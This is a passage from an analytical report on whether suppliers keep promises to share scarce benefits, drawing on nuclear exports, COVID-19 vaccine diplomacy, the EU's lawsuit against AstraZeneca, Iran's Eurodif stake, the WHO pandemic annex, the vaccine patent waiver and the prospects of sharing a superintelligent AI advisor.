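The end of the Cold War gives stronger evidence that rivalry mattered, though the American nuclear industry was already weak by then. With no rival superpower, Clinton's government paid little attention to nuclear exports. The United States exported six power reactors between 1990 and 2020, while Russia exported 16. In the 1990s Russia sold reactors mainly for the money. Its government put far more into exports after 2000, when President Putin began to challenge American power. In 2006 it set aside $17 billion to build 12 reactors abroad.

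The new rivalry brought some buyers generous terms. Russia lent Bangladesh 90% of the cost of its nuclear plant for 28 years, at no more than 4% interest. It lent Belarus $10 billion for a plant near the Lithuanian border, far from the industries that needed the power, and increased its military presence nearby. A reactor runs for forty or fifty years and needs fuel throughout, so the supplier has a long-term reason to deliver but can also put pressure on the buyer for decades. The buyer can still cancel, at least before the plant is built. Finland's nuclear company cancelled its contract for a Russian reactor in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

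### Vaccines for neighbours and allies

Donors delivered 776 million COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2021, and 30% of these went directly from one government to another instead of through COVAX, according to de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng. China, Russia and India gave none of their donated doses to COVAX. The table combines de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng's percentages with the governments' announcements, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

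| Supplier | Donated | Sold | Route for donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 318 million in 2021 | None by the government, apart from loans to neighbours | COVAX and direct |
| China | About 93 million in 2021 | Most of the more than 2 billion doses it says it supplied that year | Direct |
| India | 10.7 million by the end of May 2021 | 35.8 million to other buyers and 19.9 million to COVAX | Direct |
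| Russia | Too few to rank among the 20 largest donors | No reliable total | Direct |

If China's own total is right, China gave away less than 5% of the vaccine it supplied. Its "vaccine diplomacy" was therefore mostly trade, and a country's ability to pay mattered as well as its relations with China.

Donors of Covid vaccines favoured neighbours, allies and former colonies. Myanmar and Bangladesh were among the three largest recipients of both Chinese and Indian donations, while Russia gave most to Belarus, Syria and Kyrgyzstan. Portugal sent 36% of its donations directly to its former colonies in Africa. When the United States announced its first 25 million doses in June 2021, it reserved about six million for countries it chose itself, including a million for South Korea, a rich ally whose soldiers serve alongside American troops.

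Such lists cannot separate the effect of politics from that of distance or need. *Mask Wars*, a 2020 paper by Andreas Fuchs and colleagues, tried to do this for masks, ventilators and other medical goods. It used national and provincial Chinese export data from the first two months of the global pandemic and adjusted for each importer's need. Countries with stronger past economic ties to China received more. At the provincial level, friendly political relations, such as a twinning agreement with a Chinese province, appeared to substitute for those ties. These findings suggest that a country with neither economic ties nor friendly relations would have been a low priority. They may not apply to vaccines, which fewer companies made and governments controlled more closely.

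Paraguay, which recognises Taiwan, had trouble getting vaccine from China. In March 2021 its foreign ministry said that intermediaries had offered Chinese doses if Paraguay broke off relations with Taiwan, though the ministry could not confirm that they spoke for the Chinese government. China denied attaching political conditions to its vaccine.

Sharing for political influence was at least quick. India sent its first gifts, to Bhutan and the Maldives, on 20 January 2021, five weeks before COVAX's first international shipment. But when infections surged in India, it halted exports despite its good relations with Bangladesh. Bangladesh had by then received about seven million of the 30 million doses it had ordered from the Serum Institute, plus a gift of about three million. India had an obvious interest in keeping Bangladesh friendly, since China was ready to step in, but demand for vaccine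 at home outweighed it.

### AI for partners

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI export programme. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, AI models and applications, and the government can help foreign buyers with loans and guarantees. One declared aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al.) reports that Trump administration officials see access to American AI as a way to counter rivals in emerging markets. It also warns that leading states' strategic goals may make them reluctant to share valuable resources, so the same motive could widen or restrict access.

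China made a competing offer the same month. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and said China would share its experience and products with developing countries. The proposal did not promise any country a specific amount of computing power or access to a specific model, so it would be hard to say later that China had broken it.

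In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies for AI, from critical minerals to chips. The EU and several European governments joined in June 2026 while the American government was restricting their access to the most advanced models, according to an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan. Days later the United States lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In early July the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos, though it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

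European governments had therefore agreed to help secure the holder's supplies without getting access to its best product in return. Belgium did better in 1955, when its uranium helped it get an early agreement for a research reactor. Europe also has leverage, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Pax Silica covers supply chains and includes no pledge to share models, so the United States did not break it by restricting them. The episode is better evidence of whom a holder treats as a partner, and for what purposes, than of whether it keeps its pledges.

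Supplies under the American export programme are also easier to cut off than a gift of reactors. The builder of a foreign reactor can withhold fuel or parts, but the plant may run for months on the fuel it already has. A company that provides an AI model over the internet can end access the same day. If a government shares a superintelligent advisor this way to gain influence, the recipient has to worry that any quarrel with that government could end its access.

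### Playing suppliers against each other

Recipients can also use rivalry between suppliers to their advantage. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that every nuclear supplier fears losing the sale to a competitor, so a buyer can bargain for a better product, a lower price and looser terms of use. The buyer doesn't need to hold an open auction, because each supplier knows that the buyer could go elsewhere. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten suppliers could pit four of them against each other in 210 combinations. That overstates the buyer's power, since only ten companies or governments are making offers, but even a second supplier can change the terms.

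By the mid-1970s, the United States had run out of capacity to enrich uranium for new foreign customers, but Western Europe had a second supplier. By 1977, the Soviet Union was enriching most of the European Community's fuel. Egypt never got the American reactors that Nixon had offered, but decades later Russia won the contract for Egypt's first nuclear power station with a large loan on easy terms.

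Argentina tried something similar with vaccines. By July 2021 it had received less than half of the 30 million doses of Russia's Sputnik V it had ordered. In a letter published by the newspaper La Nación, Cecilia Nicolini, an adviser to Argentina's president, complained about the delays to the Russian fund that marketed the vaccine. She pointed out the political risk her government had taken by choosing Sputnik and mentioned that a new decree would let Argentina sign contracts with American companies. The United States donated 3.5 million doses that month. Bangladesh turned to China after India's halt, receiving half a million donated doses in May and later buying larger quantities. The week of the donation, China's ambassador publicly warned Bangladesh against joining the Quad, a partnership of India, the United States, Japan and Australia.

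Better terms for a buyer may be worse for everyone else. In the nuclear market, better terms often meant weaker safeguards, and Gheorghe argues that intense competition among suppliers helped weapons technology spread. Both superpowers therefore had a reason to limit that spread. Once they cooperated, buyers had fewer alternatives, and even countries that only wanted electricity faced stricter conditions.

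Governments that depend on American AI are already looking for alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would gain from their business, told Axios that they plan to work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help design the controls rather than have them imposed. China's models strengthen the position of countries like his if they are good enough for the work those countries need done.

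A superintelligent advisor might have no such competitor. If one country's system were far better than any other, its holder would have little reason to compete for recipients, because they could only get much worse advice elsewhere. Two holders with equally capable systems could compete for other countries' support, as the superpowers did in the 1950s, or they could decide that widespread access was too dangerous and restrict it together.

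## Are binding contracts kept better than political pledges?

A recipient that cannot count on a holder's need for allies may ask for a contract instead. A contract normally fixes a quantity and a date, and lets the recipient go to a court or arbitrator that can award money or order delivery. The G7's leaders signed no such contract when they promised vaccine doses in 2021, so nobody could have sued them for sending fewer doses than promised.

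However, a contract binds only those who sign it. Gavi had a contract with the Serum Institute when India stopped vaccine exports, but India's government was not a party to it. If a government forbids delivery, the recipient may at best recover its money, which is little use while there is no vaccine to buy.

### The clauses that matter

The European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with the drug company AstraZeneca shows contract terms that are rarely seen. The company would supply the European Union (EU) with 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine at cost. The Commission, the EU's executive, agreed to pay €336 million upfront out of an estimated total of €870 million, or €2.90 a dose.

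AstraZeneca promised only to use its "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver the doses. The contract defined these as the efforts a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine. Belgian law, which governed the contract, distinguishes between promising a result and promising to try. A seller that misses a promised result has to point to something beyond its control, but if it promised only to try, the buyer has to show that it didn't try hard enough. AstraZeneca had good reason to prefer the weaker duty, since nobody knew in August 2020 whether the vaccine would work.

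An export ban will often count as force majeure, an event that excuses a party from performing, and the holder then owes nothing for the delay. Companies may try to stretch the term to cover other problems. AstraZeneca argued that its production problems were a form of force majeure, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Binding and crystal-clear’*.

Other clauses decide which buyers wait when a factory makes less than expected. AstraZeneca guaranteed that it had no other obligation that would impede its deliveries to the EU. The contract excused delays caused by competing agreements only if the Commission had made those agreements. The EU had less protection in its contract with the German company CureVac, which could cite its commitments to other buyers as a reason for delays.

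The EU could also withhold payment for late doses and end the contract after a serious breach. But the contract limited AstraZeneca's total liability to the EU, and the published copy omits the amount.

### The European Union sues AstraZeneca

The EU's contract is a useful test of whether binding contracts are kept, because few recipients could hope for as strong a position. The EU had money, lawyers, and both a court and vaccine factories on its own territory. However, it was buying for its own citizens, so the contract was not a benefit-sharing pledge.

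AstraZeneca delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses due in the first quarter of 2021, according to Medical Xpress' *Court order on AstraZeneca falls short of EU demand* (2021). It cut its target for the end of June from 300 million to 100 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AZ says EU loses legal bid for more supplies by end June* (2021). The European Commission began the contract's dispute procedure in March and sued in Brussels in April.

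The judge ruled on 18 June, in urgent proceedings that left the full case for later. She found that AstraZeneca had breached the contract by reserving for Britain a plant run by Oxford Biomedica. The contract listed the plant as a site for the EU's vaccine, and it had twice the yield of the others. AstraZeneca's lawyer had said a May 2020 agreement gave Britain priority for 100 million doses, according to DW's *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays*. The judge concluded that this conflicted with the company's guarantee to the EU.

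AstraZeneca also claimed victory, stressing in a statement in American Pharmaceutical Review, *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*, that the EU had no right of priority over other customers. The two findings are compatible because the EU could not demand priority, but AstraZeneca could not give Britain priority over the EU after guaranteeing that no other contract conflicted with the EU's.

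A Belgian judge ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million vaccine doses to the EU by 27 September, on top of those from the first quarter, or pay €10 for each missing dose, more than three times the price. But the European Commission acknowledged in *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) that the company had already delivered more than 40 million doses since the end of March, which counted towards the 50 million. The order therefore required fewer than 10 million more in three months. The Commission had wanted 90 million by the end of June.

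The parties settled on 3 September. AstraZeneca made a firm commitment to supply the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, on a schedule set out by the European Commission (2021). The EU would receive rebates of 10% to 40% for late doses, up to a cap, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and AstraZeneca reach agreement on ending litigation*.

| By the end of | Due under the original contract | Delivered, or due under the settlement | Ratio |
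|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 120 million | 30 million | 25% |
| June 2021 | 300 million | about 100 million | 33% |
| September 2021 | 300 million | 160 million | 53% |
| December 2021 | 300 million | 235 million | 78% |
| March 2022 | 300 million | 300 million | 100% |

If AstraZeneca kept to the settlement and delivered steadily within each quarter, the EU's doses were an average of five months late. COVAX's were 7.6 months late on a similar assumption. But the EU had received only a third of its order by its deadline, while COVAX had shipped almost half of its target by its own. The EU's deadline was six months earlier, when manufacturers were still learning to make the vaccine.

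It is hard to tell how many extra doses the suit secured, since output was rising anyway. By September the EU had less need for AstraZeneca's doses. It was getting most of its supply from Pfizer and BioNTech and planned to pass some of AstraZeneca's doses to other countries, Reuters reported in an article carried by London South East (2021). The Commission also declined its option on another 100 million doses, according to Associated Press' *EU, AstraZeneca reach deal to end vaccine delivery dispute* (2021).

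The EU also had leverage outside court. It began requiring permits for vaccine exports in January 2021, and in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, which had its own contract with the company. The EU thus pressured a late supplier by making another customer wait. A country without vaccine factories could not have done the same.

### Iran and the Eurodif plant

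Part-ownership of the source may be no safer than a purchase contract. Iran was one of five countries that owned Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, but it never received any fuel. In 1974 the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the plant. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

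Iran broke the arrangement first. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then demanded its loan back, while French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled contracts. The law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) concerns the companies' attempt to seize the loan repayments due to Iran. The holder of a benefit can thus use money the recipient has already paid as security in a dispute.

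By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. Its foreign minister was in Paris that July to settle the debt. French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported that he asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. France refused, saying that the contract had expired in 1990. By then Iran was also under Western sanctions.

The final settlement that year gave Iran $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so this sum bought less than the original $1 billion had. Iran also kept an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium.

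Iran cites Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. That is unfair to France in one respect, because France could hardly be expected to hold a place open for twelve years for a customer that had cancelled. But Iran's experience does show that a shareholding secures little when the plant is in another country. The contract helped Iran recover money but could not make France deliver uranium. Eurodif operated only under French law, and its foreign partners had no access to the technology.

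### Putting fuel beyond politics

Countries with better records than Iran also worried about their fuel supply, especially after Canada's embargo and the American law of 1978. In 1980 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all members, to agree on principles for more predictable nuclear trade. Developing countries wanted suppliers to stop adding conditions to contracts they had already signed, but suppliers wanted to remain free to do so in case a customer came to look dangerous. The committee suspended its work in 1987 without agreeing on the principles.

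Later proposals tried to limit the damage from a cut-off instead of forbidding it. The main result is the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, enough for one large power reactor's first load of fuel or about three refuellings. Donors gave $150 million to buy the uranium and run the bank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, pledged the first $50 million with Warren Buffett's backing, and the United States gave nearly as much.

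The bank releases fuel only if the recipient meets several conditions:

- an exceptional event has cut off its supply, and it cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source;
- it has full-scope safeguards in force;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the Board has no safeguards issue about it under consideration;
- it pays the market price in advance.

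The IAEA's director general decides whether a country meets these conditions, so governments do not vote on each request. The agency already owns the uranium, which makes the bank more dependable than a promise to provide fuel later, though no country has yet needed the bank.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan would not have helped India in 1980, because India refused full-scope safeguards. It would not help Iran now either. The bank protects a country with a good safeguards record from a political quarrel or a commercial failure, which may be all that its donors wanted. Even that protection is limited, because Kazakhstan has no ocean port and fuel for most customers would have to cross Russia or China. The IAEA arranged transit with both, but either government could still stop a shipment.

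Britain proposed a remedy for export bans. Under a model agreement that the IAEA's Board approved in 2011, a supplier's government promises in advance not to block enrichment services for political reasons, though it can still block them over proliferation concerns. The exception is reasonable, but Canada and the United States cited such concerns when they cut off India.

### Do states promise only what they would do anyway?

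A high rate of kept promises may be weak evidence that promises bind states, because governments may sign only what they already intend to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in their 1996 paper *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though punishment is rare, and inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that many treaties require little of the states that sign them.

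One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty. A deeper treaty usually leaves more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier punishment. A holder that cares only about its own interest keeps a promise if *G* is less than *p* × *L*, where *G* is what it gains by breaking the promise, *p* is the chance of punishment and *L* is the loss if punishment comes. Suppose a company can gain €4 by selling a promised dose to someone else, and faces an even chance of a €10 penalty. Its expected loss is €5, so it delivers the dose as promised. If a shortage raises the gain to €8, the same penalty no longer deters it.

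Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states often break treaties by accident, because the text is vague or the government lacks the means to comply, in which case punishment would do little good. AstraZeneca's poor yields fit this argument, since they were a problem of capacity and a penalty could not have made its European plants more productive. But the company chose to reserve its best plant for Britain, and that is what the judge condemned.

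Political scientists have also tried to measure whether a commitment changes behaviour. Beth Simmons studied a rule of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. Members that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for imports. She found in 2000 that governments that accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments had mostly lifted such restrictions before accepting the rule, and that much of the effect disappeared once she corrected for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

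The best test is a government whose preferences change after it has signed. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren examined such cases in 2009 and found that the same rule still restrained governments that had moved away from the policy. Apparently, promises can bind governments somewhat, at least where breaking them would alarm lenders.

The selection argument explains why the G7 delivered about 102% of the doses it pledged by its deadline, while AstraZeneca delivered only 33% of the EU's contracted doses on time. The G7 made its pledge in June 2021, when its members could already expect a surplus, whereas AstraZeneca made its commitment before it had a vaccine. The G7 promised something much easier, so the difference in ratios is almost no evidence about whether pledges bind better than contracts. The court's order to AstraZeneca was also easy to obey, because it required fewer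 doses than the company already planned to deliver.

The argument fits Tarapur less well. The United States came to regret its 1963 promise, yet Carter fought Congress to allow the 1980 shipments, partly because a breach might free India from its own obligations. The agreement delayed the cut-off and helped India get a replacement supplier, which is more than India could have expected from a political pledge.

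Contracts therefore seem to improve on pledges mainly when the recipient can penalize a supplier that fails to deliver, as the EU and India could. Contracts also make failure easier to prove. But none of the contracts here made a government export something it had decided to keep.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members are now trying to extend the flu contracts' approach to other diseases. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part, the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), for later. They cannot ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex.

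In a pandemic emergency, the agreement's target is for each "participating manufacturer" to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its real-time production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. The manufacturer is to donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. A hypothetical company making 50 million doses a month would offer WHO 10 million, at least five million of them free. This would be stricter than the flu contracts, which allow a company to avoid donating any vaccine. But the agreement does not define a participating manufacturer or stop governments from banning exports.

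Developing countries want companies to sign contracts with WHO before receiving samples or genetic sequences. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the "federated model" proposed by the African countries. Samples and data would stay with countries or regional centres. A manufacturer would accept an access agreement with the centre and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Indonesia, speaking for a wider group of countries, said none of them wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

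Mandatory contracts would solve part of the selection problem. When signing is voluntary, companies that expect to give up little by keeping the promise are the most likely to sign. A company that expects its vaccine to be the one everyone needs has the strongest reason not to sign.

Anyone can copy a genetic sequence from an open database without giving a name or accepting any terms, which is how makers of recombinant flu vaccine can avoid WHO's contracts. The dispute is over whether to require registration, which would let WHO see who has used the data and hold them to a contract. Supporters of open access argue that it speeds up vaccine development. Chinese scientists published the first coronavirus sequence in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days.

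Registration also works only if there is no open copy elsewhere. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty Reveal* reports that Swiss-based researchers recently put a hantavirus sequence in the Pathoplexus database without restrictions, while researchers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted the use of their Ebola sequences in the same database. Pakistan told negotiators that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as lawful, traceable access. That is true, but a vaccine maker under time pressure may need only one copy. A proposed compromise would let each country choose between open and registered databases, and countries that chose open ones would give up some leverage.

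Countries also disagree about what providers would owe. In September negotiators had not settled whether sharing samples and sequences would be a legal duty, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Many rich countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. A delegate from a developing country replied that his side could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Health Policy Watch reports, however, that the EU has accepted some sharing of products in international health emergencies short of a pandemic.

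By late April 2026 the United States, which has left WHO, had signed nearly three dozen bilateral health agreements, under which countries would share pathogen samples and data with the American government in return for aid. These agreements could give companies another way to avoid WHO's contracts.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Their ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new deadline. They made progress on a legally binding system for sharing benefits, according to an AFP report published by Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, and plan three more rounds between January and March. If a pandemic started before the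 annex took effect, WHO would have no binding benefit-sharing contracts for any disease except influenza.

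## Does it help that AI advice can be copied?

Most of the promises so far concerned things that run out. A vaccine dose that protects someone in Ghana can't also protect someone in Britain, so some buyers have to wait even under a strict contract. But if a superintelligent advisor works out how to treat a drug-resistant infection, its holder can send the answer to every health ministry in the world and still have it. Many holders broke their promises because they needed what they had promised to give away, so a promise to share advice that can be copied ought to be much more reliable.

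Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and excludable if its owner can stop people from using it. A vaccine dose is rival and excludable. Street lighting is non-rival, and it is hard to stop passers-by from using it. An encrypted television channel is non-rival but excludable, because viewers who don't pay can't watch it. An AI's answers are most like the television channel. The holder loses nothing when others copy an answer, but can still withhold it.

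### A small share of a large fortune

AI might also make its holder so rich that sharing money would hardly matter to it. Suppose AI raised the output of an economy the size of the United States' tenfold, from about $30 trillion a year to $300 trillion. If the country gave away 1%, it would keep $297 trillion, nearly ten times what it had before. Recipients would get $3 trillion, which is a tenth of the country's former output and roughly fourteen times the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024.

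Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a moral argument from the same idea. Many people would agree that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if we can do it at little cost to ourselves. They consider the objection that advanced AI is very expensive to build, and reply that the cost should be judged against the gains. If the advisor already exists, a simpler reply is that its holder has spent the development money whether or not it shares the answers, although it may be counting on sales to earn that money back.

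Ordinary commerce might spread the benefits without any pledge. After OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open mathematics problems, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that everyone in the world would soon be able to use it and that its cost would fall dramatically within months (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Clare and colleagues note that software spreads more easily than physical technology and that the best-known chatbots are already available in most countries. They add that people without computers or reliable internet will benefit less.

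The history of foreign aid gives the abundance argument some support. Aid from rich countries fell from about half of one per cent of their national income in the early 1960s to about a third of one per cent in 2024, but they became so much richer that the amount still grew several times over after inflation. Recipients can therefore gain as a holder gets richer, even if the holder becomes no more generous. The Cali Fund suggests that wealth alone may not be enough, though. It is nearly empty, even though the large drug companies could have paid their suggested contributions out of a tiny part of their profits.

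### What a hard answer costs

Copying an answer takes almost no computing power, but producing one takes more, and a holder's supply is limited at any moment. Suppose its computers can handle 1,000 hard questions a day, and it has promised 20% of them, or 200, to other countries. In a normal week its own people ask 700 questions a day, so it can keep the promise without refusing any of their questions and still have capacity for 100 more.

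Then an epidemic begins, and the holder's hospitals and laboratories want to ask 1,500 questions a day. The holder can answer 800 of them if it keeps its promise and 1,000 if it breaks it. Each question it answers for another country now displaces one of its own, as each exported dose did in 2021. The holder could build more data centres, but probably not before the epidemic had passed.

Copying makes this conflict less severe. Suppose 120 of the other countries' 200 questions are about the virus itself, and the holder would ask them anyway. It can get each of those answers once and send copies. The other 80 are about things like one country's hospitals or supply routes, so they need separate work. The holder gives up 80 answers to keep its promise instead of 200. Unlike vaccine doses, advice is easier to share when everyone has the same problem.

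Using AI to solve a hard mathematical problem can cost hundreds of dollars. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

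The failures cost far more than the successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) puts the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, because a $300 attempt succeeded only about 3% of the time. Epoch AI also ran attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. In all, Astra solved five problems, and the computing cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. At that price, a holder could easily afford to solve a few problems for other countries, but perhaps not every problem they asked about.

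The size of the budget also determined which problems Astra could solve. Every successful attempt on three of the five problems cost more than $300, and one cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. A recipient with the same model but a $300 limit could not have solved those three problems. A promise of access to an advisor therefore means little unless it specifies how much computing power is included.

These figures may overstate what an ordinary answer costs, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. For an earlier problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Prices will probably fall too, and an expensive question may become cheap within a year. But the holder may still have no capacity to spare, because it can use cheaper computing to attempt harder questions.

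Once someone has found a proof, everyone can have it. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the Erdős problems at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by the end of that month. OpenAI's release is the best recent evidence for the hopeful view, since the company gave away answers that had probably cost it a good deal. However, OpenAI had chosen the questions and had not released the model that answered them, so other mathematicians could read the proofs but could not put their own questions to the model.

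### Advice that loses value when shared

Some advice is useful mainly because other people don't have it. Suppose an advisor correctly predicts that copper will rise from $10,000 to $11,000 a tonne. If the advisor's holder buys 10,000 tonnes before anyone else knows, it makes $10 million. If it tells other traders first, and their buying pushes the price to $10,900, the same purchase makes it only $1 million. The forecast is still non-rival in the economists' sense, since everyone can read it, but sharing it has removed most of the holder's profit.

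Patents give the holder a different reason to wait. In most countries an inventor who publishes an idea before applying for a patent loses the right to one, so the holder would normally file first and share later. Recipients would then get the knowledge but might have to pay to use it. The holder could also refuse to license the patent to a foreign company that competes with its own companies.

In bargaining and defence, the recipient may be the party the holder wants an advantage over. A government won't readily help a trading partner work out the lowest tariff it would accept, or help a rival find its submarines. Giving both sides of a negotiation the same advisor could help them find a deal that suits both, but a holder that expects to gain from the other side's ignorance has little reason to share it.

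### Answers that are dangerous

Clare and colleagues warn that sharing AI may increase risks by giving more people access to systems with dangerous capabilities. Copying makes this problem worse because anyone who obtains a method for making a pathogen more deadly can pass it on indefinitely, whereas a country can't turn one dose of vaccine into a million. Inspectors can count uranium and check whether any is missing, but nobody can count or recall the copies of an answer.

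A dispute over bird flu research shows how hard it is to share such knowledge selectively. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, found changes that let H5N1 viruses spread through the air between ferrets. That December the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended leaving the details out of the published papers. Officials considered giving the full versions only to people with a good reason to see them, but found no practical way to do so. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to an American journal.

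After reviewing revised versions, the advisers changed their minds, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, so withholding the results could have denied Indonesia information about a danger to its own people. A superintelligent advisor would constantly raise the same difficulty. For example, knowing which mutations help a virus spread is useful both to a health ministry watching for an epidemic and to someone who wants to start one.

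### Knowledge kept secret

The Chamberlens could have taught other surgeons to use their forceps and still used the design themselves, but they kept it secret. Others benefited only after Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, independently invented a similar device and demonstrated it in 1723. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that forceps were part of standard practice within a decade. If nobody else can build an advisor as good as the holder's, independent invention may not end the secrecy as it did with forceps.

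Governments can also withhold knowledge by law, even from an ally that helped to create it. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full collaboration on atomic energy after Japan's defeat. The United States would have lost no knowledge by sharing it, but in 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, passed an Atomic Energy Act that prevented the country from doing so. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and close nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958.

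The holder of an online advisor, or the holder's government, can cut off access to it without having to keep each answer secret. The United States cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### The fight over vaccine patents

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether those who knew how to make vaccines would share that knowledge while doses were scarce. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend parts of its intellectual property agreement (TRIPS), which requires members to protect patents and trade secrets. The proposal covered all technologies for preventing, containing or treating COVID-19 and would have applied to every WTO member, according to IPWatchdog's *WTO Announces COVID Vaccine Waiver Deal That Virtually No One Wants* (2022). Most developed countries opposed it, though the United States announced support for a waiver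 in May 2021.

The WTO took almost 20 months to reach a decision. By then the proposal had 65 co-sponsors and the support of more than 100 members, as South Centre's *SC Statement* (2022) records. The WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) was much narrower than what they had asked for:

- It covers patents needed to make COVID-19 vaccines, and leaves out tests and treatments.
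- Only developing countries can use it, and those that already make COVID-19 vaccines are encouraged to promise not to.
- A government can let a manufacturer use a patent without the owner's consent and export any proportion of the vaccine to other developing countries.
- It lasts five years.

The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022) calls the WTO's decision a patent-related waiver. SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022 on the Decision of the WTO* (2022), from a Max Planck research initiative, says the decision waived no intellectual property rights as such and mostly clarified what governments could already do. The main change was the freedom to export. The decision gave manufacturers no right to the companies' unpublished know-how.

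Apparently no country has used the WTO decision on COVID-19 vaccine patents. According to IPWatchdog's *ITC Report on TRIPS COVID IP Waiver Extension Plays it Safe* (2023), the US International Trade Commission found that no country had used a compulsory licence for COVID-19 vaccines by September 2023. Such a licence overrides a patent owner's refusal. Members reported no use of the decision in 2025, according to the WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026). The decision expires on 17 June 2027.

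Bio.News' *WTO Ministerial ends, no expansion of COVID IP waiver*, from the American biotechnology lobby, argues that this proves the waiver unnecessary, since companies made more than 11 billion doses in 2021. But most people in low-income countries had received none by the end of that year. The decision also came when vaccines were becoming plentiful. A critic quoted by IPWatchdog expected a new vaccine to take two to three years to reach the market, leaving its maker only a few years to sell it under the decision. The lack of use in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of whether a broader waiver would have helped in 2020.

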